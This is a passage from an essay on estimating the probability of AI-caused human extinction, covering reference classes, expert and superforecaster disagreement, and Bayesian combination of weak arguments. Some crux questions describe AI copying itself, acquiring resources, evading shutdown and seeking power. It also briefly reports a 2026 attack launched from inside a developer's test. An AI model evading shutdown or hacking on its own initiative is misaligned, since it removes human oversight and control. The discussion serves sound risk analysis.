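
Sceptics can reasonably reply that successor species had thousands of years or more to displace their predecessors, and nothing in that record implies that displacement happens within a human lifetime. A person could therefore take the comparison seriously and still assign a low prior to extinction by 2100.

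To choose between the classes on their merits, a reader has to ask why the past cases turned out as they did. Earlier inventions had no aims of their own and did little unless people used them. Humans were dangerous to mammoths because they were better at getting what they wanted. So a reader has reason to compare AI with inventions if they expect it to remain a tool, and with species if they expect it to pursue goals. But a prior chosen this way already includes the argument about goals, so a reader who later adds that argument as fresh evidence counts it twice.

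Another limitation of the record of inventions is that it is good evidence that people recover from failures, but much poorer evidence about a failure nobody would survive. Past inventions did plenty of damage before people learned to manage them. This limitation comes up in two interviews that Koçak and colleagues compare. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, says that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, says that there is no second chance with existential risks.

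### Deferring to experts, forecasters and markets

Someone who finds all this too arbitrary may prefer to borrow an estimate from people who know more, but it is hard to choose which people. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%, which differ by a factor of about eight, or three bits.

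AI experts understand the technology, but some of them may have entered the field because they already feared it. Superforecasters have proved their skill, though mostly on short-term questions. In one competition that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days. They also cite a study of 25-year forecasts, in which experts did better than simple extrapolation on some kinds of question but were much less accurate than in forecasts of two years or less. Nobody knows how much of that skill remains in forecasts eighty years ahead.

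The superforecasters also got some short-range AI forecasts wrong. In 2022 they expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected this in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. A secondary account, You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reports that a follow-up in September 2025 found both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress, and that the superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that later occurred.

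These misses weaken any argument that extinction is unlikely because AI progress will be slow. They don't show that the superforecasters' extinction estimate is too low, since a person can be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right about how dangerous it is.

Surveys of AI researchers avoid relying on a few hand-picked experts. In 2023 Astral Codex Ten cited one by Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, as suggesting that the median researcher gave a 5% to 10% chance, well above the superforecasters' estimate. But people who build AI systems have no record of forecasting extinctions, and building a system takes different skills from predicting what a society will do with it.

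The price of a contract that pays out on human extinction is almost no guide to how likely extinction is. Nobody would be alive to collect, so even a trader who expects extinction has little reason to buy the contract, however cheap. Investors' other behaviour, such as how much they save, might reveal their fears indirectly, but a person who sees a small chance of disaster each year would probably save much as before.

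Using anybody's opinion as a prior also risks double counting. The experts and forecasters had heard many of the arguments about AI before they gave their numbers, so a reader who starts from the experts' 3% and raises it for each argument the experts had already considered is counting those arguments twice. Deferring to others works better as a check on a finished estimate than as a starting point.

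### Starting from ignorance

Someone who trusts no reference class or expert might appeal to our ignorance of the future, as the economist Tyler Cowen did in 2023 on his blog *Marginal Revolution*. He pointed out that nobody at the start of printing or the fossil-fuel era foresaw the changes those technologies would bring, and that nobody can foresee what AI will bring. He called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", and thought people should go ahead with AI.

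Alexander replied that Cowen had committed the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to conclude that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and hardly anyone would find that reassuring.

He also tries to construct a sound version of Cowen's argument. Perhaps Cowen meant that things seldom kill humanity, so people should keep a low estimate unless there are strong arguments to the contrary. This reasoning is fine, since weak arguments move a person only slightly from a low starting estimate. But that starting estimate needs support from something other than ignorance, and the best candidate is the record of past inventions, which has the difficulties already described.

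Or perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is only one of many possible futures, so its probability is small. Alexander answers by listing what the aliens might want. They could be scientists, missionaries, or travelers who need uranium for their reactor. If he lists a hundred possibilities and death is one of them, the probability of death is 1%, and he can halve it by adding a hundred more harmless ones. The figure depends on how finely someone divides the harmless outcomes, which has no bearing on what the aliens will do.

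A claim should not get a probability of zero just because nobody can prove it. Alexander recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors who found no studies of whether the virus spread between people told the public there was no evidence that it did. There was also no evidence that it didn't, and the virus turned out to spread between people.

Alexander's rule for total ignorance is 50%. He says a person asked whether "bloxors" are "greeblic" should give even odds, because the words mean nothing to her. Applied to AI, this rule would give a far higher starting probability of catastrophe than any count of past inventions, about ten bits above 0.1%.

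But the rule has the same fault as the list of aliens. Suppose someone who says she knows nothing gives a 50% probability to AI killing everyone by 2100. She has equal reason to give 50% to AI leaving people alive but powerless, and 50% to AI making them rich and free. These outcomes exclude one another, yet their probabilities add up to 150%. Even odds make sense when a statement and its denial are equally mysterious, but "AI will kill everyone by 2100" describes one kind of future, and its denial covers all the rest.

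Alexander does not apply the rule to AI. He reached his 33% estimate by thinking about the question at length, and he complains that Cowen gave no number and no argument for one. He is right that uncertainty alone can't support a low estimate, and for the same reason it can't support a high one.

One of Cowen's points remains unanswered because none of Alexander's three readings covers it. Cowen wrote that destruction is easier to describe than the many ways things hold together, so people who reason about the future from scratch grow more pessimistic the longer they go on. If so, that is a reason to give less weight to the arguments people come up with, but it doesn't help anyone choose a prior.

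### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and the concerned

If priors cause much of the disagreement, exchanging arguments shouldn't remove it. A 2023 project by the Forecasting Research Institute came close to testing this. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 people, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of this concerned group. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, describes the project.

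In this method, called adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to state each other's views fairly and to find evidence that would change their minds. For eight weeks in April and May, participants read background material and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarize the other's position. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

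All of them estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. In odds, the gap between them shrank from 8.4 doublings to 7.7, which is still a factor of about 208. Eight weeks of organized argument therefore narrowed the gap by about two thirds of a doubling, and the argument may not account for all of that. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three gave the response of governments and the public to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began, and regulators were starting to react.

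The groups' disagreement did not come from misunderstanding. When the organizers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, each group's summary of its opponents' arguments largely matched what the opponents wrote themselves. There was one notable gap, which a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. The sceptics' list of their opponents' best arguments left out a concerned participant's view that survival requires many things to go right.

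The 7.7 bits are a gap between people whom the organizers chose because they disagreed, so they don't measure disagreement in the wider world. They also belong to one particular question, and the gap shrinks dramatically when the question changes:

| AI causes | Median sceptic | Median concerned | Gap in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 7.7 bits |
| The death of over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 5.5 bits |
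| At least one of several severe harms before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 2.7 bits |
| At least one of those harms within a thousand years | 30% | 40% | 0.6 bits |

The severe harms include extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. The last line shows that the sceptics do not think AI is harmless. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, with median estimates of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned.

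The two groups disagree about what happens afterwards. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and slow adoption. They also put about a 20% chance on powerful AI being developed by 2100 but not widely used, compared with 4% for the concerned group. The sceptics' 0.12% is therefore their estimate of the chance that AI will kill nearly everyone this century, and people who cite it as a low estimate of the danger from AI in general are misreading it.

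### Which side is making the extraordinary claim

The Institute considered four explanations for the disagreement: the groups had not understood each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the long run, and they viewed the world differently in ways that go well beyond AI.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity improbable. The concerned started from the extinctions of other species that followed the arrival of humans. The sceptics therefore thought it would take extraordinary evidence to show that humanity, after surviving for so long, will die out within one lifetime, while the concerned thought the same of the claim that people will remain safe beside something much more capable than they are.

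The two starting points also affect how people lay out the argument. One concerned participant summarized the sceptics' view as "extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would all have to happen, and the concerned side's view as "non-extinction looks conjunctive". Carlsmith and Soares used these two layouts, and people seem to prefer the one in which the outcome they already find strange requires many steps.

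Two people with the same prior could still disagree about how much weight theoretical arguments deserve. Concerned participants gave weight to arguments with many logical steps, while sceptics doubted that such arguments help anyone forecast. Readers of the Institute's summary disagreed about why. One suggested that the concerned have to use theory because they predict a break with the past, while sceptics can point to the record. Another replied that this is no excuse, because long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong. Someone also asked whether the concerned trust such arguments on every subject or only on this one. If only on this one, they might be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. The Institute has said it would like to study the question in other debates.

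The second reader's point is a good reason for caution, but it can't explain a gap of 7.7 bits by itself. Someone who ignores every theoretical argument stays at her prior, so a sceptic who did this would need some other reason to have started at 0.1%, such as the belief that the world changes slowly. That belief is a generalization about the past and, like the count of inventions, depends on which part of the past one looks at.

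Podcast guests disagree in similar ways. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and used the models to find the basic disagreements in each pair. Claims about present or past facts made up 39% of the premises in an average pair but only 19% of the basic disagreements. Claims about what causes what made up 40% of the disagreements, and forecasts another 26%. Values made up a smaller share of the disagreements than of the premises. The speakers mostly agreed on what has happened so far and on what would be bad, but they disagreed about how the world works. Beliefs about how the world works affect which reference classes seem apt and which seem absurd.

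### Questions that would change their minds

Besides arguing, the participants looked for cruxes, which are observable questions whose answers would change someone's estimate. They and the organizers suggested about 250, and the group spent about ten minutes each forecasting 33 of them and forecast four more at length. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was by 2030 and what their estimate of the main risk would be if it happened. The organizers then calculated how much each answer could be expected to change participants' estimates, based on the size of each possible change and its probability.

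The table gives median answers for six of the questions. Before considering any of these events, the median sceptic's estimate was about 0.1% and the median concerned participant's was 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics / concerned | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild | 1% / 25% | 1% | 25% |
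| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 3% / 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% / 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% / 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% / 30% | 0.2% | 30% |

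The first event was the best crux, but it was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. That figure is based on a mid-range pair of participants, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If evaluators found the abilities, the sceptic would barely move and the concerned participant would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap. If evaluators found nothing by the end of 2030, the concerned participant would fall to 19.4%, and this case accounts for nearly all the expected narrowing.

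Sceptics would take such a finding more seriously than that pair suggests. It would raise the median sceptic's probability from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase, or 3.3 bits. She would still be five bits below a concerned participant at 25%. The expected effect of the answer on sceptics' estimates was small because they gave the finding only a 1% chance.

No question could have been expected to change the sceptics' estimates much, for a reason that applies to any subject, including AI. A person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, weighted by their probabilities. If her estimate is 0.1% and she thinks there is a 10% chance that it will soon be 1%, that possibility accounts for the whole 0.1%, so her estimate would have to fall to zero in every other case. A sceptic at 0.1% who is reasoning consistently therefore expects that she will probably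 never be much more worried, and if she is wrong, only evidence she thought unlikely will show her that.

The two groups' responses to a possible theoretical solution to alignment show how differently they treat theory. Both gave such a solution a 5% chance, but it would lower the concerned group's estimate from 25% to 2%, a shift of four bits, and would not move the median sceptic at all. However, a panel chosen by the concerned side would decide whether a solution counted, so that side's shift would partly reflect its trust in its own experts.

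Trust mattered elsewhere too, because deference can't settle a dispute when each side defers only to people who share its views. Among the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the concerned it was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said the result would not change their estimates. One explained that those researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so he saw no reason to follow them if they changed their minds.

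Participants even disagreed about whether some evidence would make a catastrophe more or less likely. One longer-range question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Ten participants said such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign that AI had become very powerful, others as a sign that people had managed to control it. The two groups would first have to agree whether the likelihood ratio for this crux is above or below 1.

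The exact figures are not very reliable because there were only 22 participants, some of whom spent ten minutes thinking about an event. The broad pattern is more reliable because it appears across many questions. No single observation that the participants could think of for the next seven years would remove more than a small part of the disagreement.

### Where the cruxes stand in 2026

Some of these questions now have partial answers. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is relevant to the question about evaluators but does not settle it. That question requires an evaluator to conclude that AI systems can do all three things in the wild, including evading attempts to switch them off, and an attack launched from inside a developer's own test does not show that they can.

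The attack comes closer to satisfying the question about disabling a power-seeking system. The project counts hacking that an AI system undertakes on its own initiative, though somebody would have to judge whether the developer's response amounted to trying to disable the system. If it did, an event that the median sceptic gave a 5% chance has happened four years early. By their own forecasts, the median sceptic should then double her estimate to 0.2% and the median concerned participant should go to 30%, which would still leave a gap of 7.7 bits between them.

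The question about alignment researchers names Christiano, Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Christiano's recent estimates have risen, and Soares still calls extinction the most likely outcome. Unless Christiano or Soares changes his view, Nanda, Ngo and Shah would all have to halve their estimates by 2030. Hubinger's estimate also doesn't suggest that alignment researchers have accepted a theoretical solution.

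Most of the remaining questions will have answers in 2030, and the Institute asks how much the side that proves right should then be trusted about 2100. Accurate forecasts of what AI can do would be a reason to trust that side's view of how fast AI advances, but weaker evidence that it is right about whether very capable systems will want to harm people or whether people could stop them. The two groups differed most on these last two questions.

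## Adding up weak arguments

Two people who agree on a prior of 1% can still disagree about how much several weak arguments should change it. One may think that six poor arguments are no better than one, while the other thinks that together they make a decent case. Philosophers of religion had this dispute decades before anyone had it about AI.

### Leaky buckets

Critics have found faults in every traditional proof that God exists. Some believers have replied that the proofs might still succeed together. The philosopher Antony Flew, then a prominent atheist, answered in 1966 that if one leaky bucket won't hold water, there is no reason to think that ten will.

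Either side can use the image. In *The New Atheism*, Michael Poole accuses atheist writers of the same tactic of presenting individually defective arguments as though they should persuade when added together.

The theologian and philosopher Basil Mitchell defended what he called a cumulative case. RE:quest's *Cumulative Case Apologetics* (2020), a teaching sheet on his view, compares it to a trial in which lawyers offer many pieces of evidence. Stephen Law (2017) develops the comparison in *A 'cumulative case' for the existence of God?*, although he rejects the case for God. Suppose Jones is on trial for murdering Smith, and he had a motive and an opportunity but no alibi. Investigators found fibres from his clothing at the scene, an eyewitness says she saw him do it, and a cellmate says he confessed. Jones could explain away any one of these, since cellmates lie and eyewitnesses make mistakes,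 but a jury could reasonably convict him on all of them together.

Richard Swinburne used probability theory to formalize the cumulative case for God's existence in *The Existence of God* (1979), as Gutenson (1997) recounts in *What Swinburne Should Have Concluded*. Swinburne distinguishes arguments that make their conclusion more likely than not from those that only make it more likely than it was before. According to Internet Infidels, he claims only the second kind of success for the argument from the existence of the universe. The blogger exapologist (2007), in *Philosophical Gerrymandering and Cumulative Case Arguments For Theism*, thinks that no single argument makes God's existence more probable than not, but concedes that all of them together might.

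Swinburne also answered that ten leaky buckets will hold water if you jam them together so that the holes in one sit against the solid parts of the next.

Flew and Swinburne can both be right, because an argument that fails as a proof may give its conclusion no support or only weak support. If an eyewitness turns out to have been in another city, his testimony has a likelihood ratio of 1, and ten such witnesses still have a combined ratio of 1. An eyewitness who saw the killer from a long way off proves little, but his testimony might have a ratio of 1.5. Ten independent witnesses like him would have a combined ratio of about 58, or nearly six bits. So when an argument fails as a proof, one still has to ask whether it gives any support.

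Law makes a different objection, that many supposed cumulative cases for God have an essential part, and if it fails, the remaining arguments fit rival conclusions just as well. An argument that something created the universe, for instance, does little to show that the creator is good. In Jones's trial, by contrast, the fibres and the confession still count against Jones if the eyewitness drops out. Bradley makes a related complaint about Swinburne's argument from fine-tuning, the apparent suitability of the universe for life. He says the method can't single out traditional theism from a vast number of competitors, and that combining the argument with others doesn't remove the problem.

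The same complaint applies to catastrophe claims about AI. Evidence that AI systems will become extremely powerful equally supports the prediction that they will kill everyone and the prediction that they will cure most diseases.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

For independent arguments, Bayes' rule extends in the obvious way:

new odds = old odds × first ratio × second ratio × third ratio, and so on

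Six arguments that each double the odds together multiply them by 64. Someone who starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, ends at 64 to 99, which is 39%. Someone who starts at 0.1% ends at 6%, and someone who starts at 10% ends at 88%. Each doubling of the odds is one bit of evidence, so the six arguments add up to six bits.

Arguments against the claim belong in the same product, with ratios below 1. If four opposing arguments each halve the odds, the total multiplier falls from 64 to 4, and the person who started at 1% ends at about 4%. An equal number of equally strong arguments on each side leaves everyone at their prior, whether or not that is 50%.

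It may seem arbitrary to say that an argument doubles the odds. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2015), in *Counting up arguments*, built a toy model in which the doubling follows from simple assumptions. Each argument is valid and has one controversial premise. Before anyone notices the argument, the premise and the conclusion each have a 50% chance of being true, and neither has any bearing on the other. That gives four equally likely combinations:

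- premise true, conclusion true
- premise true, conclusion false
- premise false, conclusion true
- premise false, conclusion false

Someone then discovers that the premise implies the conclusion, which eliminates the second combination. The conclusion is true in two of the three that remain, so its odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1. Each further argument for the conclusion doubles the odds again, and each argument against it halves them. With four arguments for and one against, the probability is 89%. With ten for and two against, it is 99.6%.

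Pruss warns that a realistic model would need other starting probabilities. The size of the effect depends on how likely the premise is to be true. A premise with a 10% chance of being true raises the odds of the conclusion by 11%, or about 0.15 bits, so it would take about seven such arguments to match one whose premise has an even chance.

The less probable the conclusion is at the start, the more the argument lowers the probability of its premise. Suppose a reader starts with the conclusion at 1% and the premise at 50%. The argument still doubles the odds of the conclusion, raising it to 2%, but the premise falls to 1%. This reader mostly learns that the premise is false. A reader who instead starts with the conclusion at 50% lowers the premise only to one third. Both readers treat the argument as equally strong evidence for the conclusion, but only the second still thinks it may well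 be sound.

This multiplication requires the arguments to be independent of each other both if the claim is true and if it is false. If they are not, the probability of each new piece of evidence has to be conditional on the pieces already counted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immediate Consequences of the Independent Evidence Conditions*.

The tenant in the earlier example heard scratching behind the wall, which had a ratio of 4 in favour of mice. If a flatmate standing beside her hears it too, she should not multiply by 4 again. Once she has heard the noise, he is almost certain to hear it whether mice or pipes are making it, so his report has a ratio close to 1. Mouse droppings in a cupboard would count as further evidence, because noisy pipes don't produce them.

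### The chance that every argument fails

One defender of weak arguments, a mathematician by training, used to look for a single strong argument on each important question, but his views kept swinging as new evidence came in. People who seemed to judge such questions better than he did relied on many weak, largely independent arguments, so he decided to do the same.

Adding up weak arguments would have worked in a well-known dispute over the age of the Earth. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated from the rate at which the Earth loses heat that it was probably about 100 million years old. Geologists who studied erosion and sediment thought it had to be older, and so did biologists who thought evolution needed more time. Their arguments were less rigorous than his calculation, but they didn't depend on his assumption about how heat moves inside the Earth, which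 was wrong. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. This case shows how weak arguments can be right when a more rigorous one is wrong, but it can't show how often that happens, because people remember it for turning out this way.

The mathematician tried his approach on a modest question, which was whether studying a quantitative subject at university raises a student's expected earnings. He listed six weak arguments that it does:

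- Graduates in these subjects earn more.
- Many of the best-paid jobs require quantitative skills.
- The degree signals intelligence to employers.
- Quantitative work trains people to test their beliefs.
- Conventional wisdom says that it pays.
- His contrarian friends had never attacked that conventional wisdom.

He then answered each argument himself. For example, engineers may earn more because they were more able to begin with. He assumed that the answers to each argument had a 50% chance of defeating it. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all six arguments are defeated is 1 in 64, or about 1.5%. He admitted that the answers were not fully independent, because two of the arguments are weakened by the same point, that these courses can lower a student's grades. He settled on about 90% confidence in the claim.

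The 1.5% is the chance that no argument survives, not the chance that the claim is false. An argument that survives is still too weak to prove the claim, and defeating an argument only returns the reader to the probability they gave the claim before hearing it.

Suppose that each surviving argument doubles the odds and each defeated one leaves them unchanged. On average three of the six survive, which multiplies the odds by 8. The mathematician thought the claim somewhat more likely than not before he made his list. From a prior of 50%, three surviving arguments raise the probability to 89%, so his 90% was reasonable. But from a prior of 1%, the same three raise it to only 7.5%. The argument about earnings succeeds largely because the claim was already believable, and a claim that humanity will soon die out doesn't usually start at even odds.

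Silver also multiplied six probabilities of one half to estimate Trump's chances, but all six steps had to happen, so the product was the probability of the outcome. When the six are separate arguments, the product is only the probability that all of them fail.

### Arguments with a common source

The most serious problem with adding up weak arguments is that they may not be independent. Suppose a reader meets six arguments for a catastrophe claim, all from one group of writers. If the claim is true, the group has an 80% chance of coming up with each argument. If it is false, the chance is 40%. Each argument therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, and if the arguments are independent, the six together have a ratio of 64.

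Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the group is an uninformative source. Perhaps its members share an assumption that makes every one of these arguments look good to them. In that case each argument has an 80% chance of appearing whether the claim is true or false. The probability of meeting all six is then:

if the claim is true: 0.8⁶ = 0.262

if the claim is false: 0.5 × 0.8⁶ + 0.5 × 0.4⁶ = 0.131 + 0.002 = 0.133

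Dividing the first by the second gives a joint likelihood ratio of 1.97. Together, the six arguments provide slightly less evidence than one of them seemed to provide alone. They raise a prior of 1% to about 2% instead of 39%.

Part of this loss comes from ordinary distrust of the source. If there is a 50% chance that the source is uninformative, a single argument has a ratio of only 1.33. Six independent arguments with that ratio, each from a different doubtful source, would have a combined ratio of 5.6. The rest of the loss, from 5.6 to 1.97, occurs because all six arguments come from the same source, so the doubt is justified for all of them or for none.

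If *u* is the chance that the source is uninformative and *n* is the number of arguments, the joint ratio in this example is:

1 ÷ (*u* + (1 − *u*) × 0.5ⁿ)

Each new argument halves the second term in the brackets, so that term soon becomes negligible. But adding arguments does not reduce *u*, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ *u*.

| Number of arguments | Source surely informative | 1% chance it is uninformative | 10% chance | 50% chance |
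|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.98 | 1.8 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 4.7 | 1.78 |
| 6 | 64 | 39 | 8.8 | 1.97 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 98 | 9.98 | 2.00 |
| Ceiling | none | 100 | 10 | 2 |

If there is a 10% chance that the source is uninformative, six arguments have a joint likelihood ratio of about 8.8, which raises the probability from a prior of 1% to 8%. Another six would add almost nothing. Moving from 1% to even odds requires a ratio of 99, so a reader who relies on one source must be about 99% sure that it is informative, however many arguments it supplies.

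A long unbroken run of arguments for a claim should also make the reader think the source is more likely to be uninformative. In the example where the claim has a prior of 1%, seeing six arguments out of six raises the probability that the source is uninformative from 50% to 97.5%. An informative source would rarely produce such a run for a claim that is probably false, whereas an uninformative one does so about a quarter of the time.

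The mathematician who defended weak arguments later described a case of this kind himself. An investor is considering investing in a new company. The industry is growing, her colleagues like it, the business plan looks good and the founders are impressive. If the industry is in a bubble, these four reasons to invest are not independent, because the bubble explains all of them. It has produced the growth, misled her colleagues, biased her own opinion of the plan, and attracted impressive people who would otherwise be doing something else.

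He suggested examining how each argument would fail. Arguments that would fail for different reasons are probably independent enough to multiply, while arguments that would all fail for the same reason should count as roughly one. This is good advice, but it only works if the investor thinks of the bubble. One of his critics doubted that people can often tell whether their arguments are independent, since the same motivated reasoning may have produced all of them.

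#### When "false" covers several possibilities

Arguments from separate sources can also be dependent, because a claim can be false in more than one way. *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (2013) gives the example of two instruments that measure the same quantity with unrelated errors. If two thermometers are in a room that you know is at exactly 20 degrees, an error in one reading doesn't help you predict the other. But if you know only that the room is not at 20 degrees, a reading of 25 on one thermometer makes a reading near 25 on the other much more likely. The readings are therefore independent if the claim "it is 20 degrees" is true and dependent if it is false.

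The claim that AI will kill everyone has the same structure. If it is false, AI may have stalled before becoming very capable, or become very capable and turned out safe. Suppose these two outcomes are equally likely. Suppose also that each of six signs of progress, such as a system outperforming experts in some field, has an 80% chance of appearing if AI is on its way to becoming very capable and a 20% chance if it is stalling. Each sign alone has a ratio of 1.6 in favour of the catastrophe. Multiplying the six ratios gives 16.8, which would raise a prior of 1% to almost 15%. The correct joint ratio is 2.0, which raises it only to 2%.

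The six signs have ruled out the futures in which AI stalls. They can't raise the probability of catastrophe any further, because they are just as likely if AI turns out powerful and safe as if it causes a catastrophe. Law's objection to cumulative cases for God rests on the same arithmetic. Raising the probability further would take another kind of evidence, such as evidence about whether people can control very capable systems.

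To apply this to a real list of arguments, a reader can sort them into groups that would fail together. Stories about engineered viruses and hacked power grids mostly belong in one group, because they all assume an AI system that sets out to harm people. Hinton's and Hubinger's estimates belong partly in the same group, since both men have heard the stories and the arguments behind them. The extinctions that followed the arrival of humans are a different kind of evidence, but a reader who used them to choose a prior has already counted them. The reader should assign one ratio to each group and multiply only those ratios.

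### Does variety help?

It seems to follow that people should want varied evidence, and philosophers have tried to state exactly when variety helps. Branden Fitelson's *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* treats two pieces of evidence as independent regarding a claim if each supports it just as strongly whether or not the other is already known. The six arguments from one doubtful source fail this test. If there is a 50% chance that the source is uninformative, the first argument raises the odds by a third, and the sixth raises them by about 1.5%.

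The more general idea, which philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, is that more diverse evidence supports a claim more strongly, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found that this isn't always true, because repeated results from one source can also be evidence that the source is reliable. Suppose a witness either knows the answer or flips a coin before each reply. If he replies six times and always gives the same answer, he probably isn't flipping a coin, because six coin flips would all match only about 3% of the time. His consistency is a reason to trust him that single answers from six different witnesses would not provide.

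How an unreliable source behaves therefore matters. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* calls a source a randomizer if it is equally likely to report a claim whether the claim is true or false. A report from a known randomizer should not change anyone's confidence in the claim. *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) points out that Bovens and Hartmann assumed unreliable sources were randomizers, and shows that the thesis holds if such sources are systematically biased instead. For example, a witness who says yes to everything will be consistent, so his consistency is no reason to trust him.

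The group of writers in the worked example resembles this biased witness more than the coin-flipper. If the group is uninformative, it produces arguments for catastrophe at the same high rate whether or not catastrophe is coming. Most people who distrust a catastrophe movement, or an industry that plays down its dangers, suspect it of bias rather than random guessing. For them, an argument from a second source should usually be worth more than another argument from the first.

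The same 2013 paper found that once sources can be partly independent, more independence does not always mean stronger support. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier found that the thesis fails in more circumstances than earlier results suggested, and that it can fail however likely the sources are to be unreliable. So the idea that evidence from a different source adds more support is a rule of thumb, and when a decision depends on it, someone has to write down how the sources might fail. These results don't justify going back to the 64 in the worked example.

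Even sources that appear separate may not be independent. Someone who is unsure about a catastrophe claim might ask three AI agents about it and find that they agree. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents that share a model family, a document collection or an upstream tool may provide much less independent information than their number suggests. The paper also found that when an outside source is wrong, a model adopts the error more often if it already found that wrong answer plausible.

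### One bit for AI doom

Logan Zoellner, a mild sceptic who puts the chance of doom at 2% to 20%, did a calculation of this kind for AI in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*. He starts from 13%, a figure taken from a market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. He then divides the arguments for doom into bad and weak ones. The bad arguments are long lists of claims that mostly lack evidence, and he ignores them. The main weak argument is that advanced AI will be powerful, that powerful systems can do unpredictable things, and that advanced AI could therefore doom everyone. He thinks most of the other weak arguments rephrase this one, so he counts them all together as one bit of evidence and moves from 13% to 30%.

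A move from 13% to 30% is too large for one bit of evidence. A probability of 13% is odds of 13 to 87, and one bit doubles those odds to 26 to 87, which is a probability of 23%. He may have read the new odds as a probability, since 26 divided by 87 is 0.30. Reaching 30% would take a likelihood ratio of 2.9, or about a bit and a half.

The slip matters less than his decision to count all the arguments together as one bit of evidence. Six one-bit arguments would together provide almost exactly that much evidence if there were a 50% chance that their common source is uninformative. If that chance were 10%, the same six arguments would raise his probability from 13% to 57%, and if they were fully independent, to 91%. Zoellner gives no calculation for the one bit. His reason for it holds for rephrased arguments, which add nothing to the original, but not for arguments that differ in substance,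 such as those other users put to him in the comments about the difficulty of giving AI systems particular goals.

He also recognizes that even one bit may be too much, because he adds it only on the assumption that nobody betting on Manifold has heard the argument that AI might be bad. The bettors surely have heard it, so he is double counting to the extent that the 13% already reflects the argument.

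His treatment of long arguments is harder to defend. When another user gave him a detailed case for doom, Zoellner replied that even if each of its ten points were 75% likely to be true, they would add up to nothing, because 0.75 multiplied by itself ten times is about 5%. That calculation is right for a chain of claims that must all be true. The other user answered that some of the points were separate arguments. If all ten were separate arguments, and independent of each other, the chance that all of them were false would be about one in a million.

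Even a chain with a 5.6% chance of holding can provide some evidence. Suppose Zoellner stood by the 75% for each point after seeing where they led, and that the chain would establish doom if it held. If it failed, he would return to 13% rather than drop to zero. His overall probability would then be about 18%, so the chain would provide roughly half a bit of evidence.

A commenter on the other side made the opposite mistake. He argued that AI could cause a mass extinction in dozens of independent ways, each with a chance of around 10%, so the chance of at least one happening is above 99%. Passing 99% takes 44 such ways. He is adding up routes to the disaster, and the calculation can't support the 10% for each route because he assumed it.

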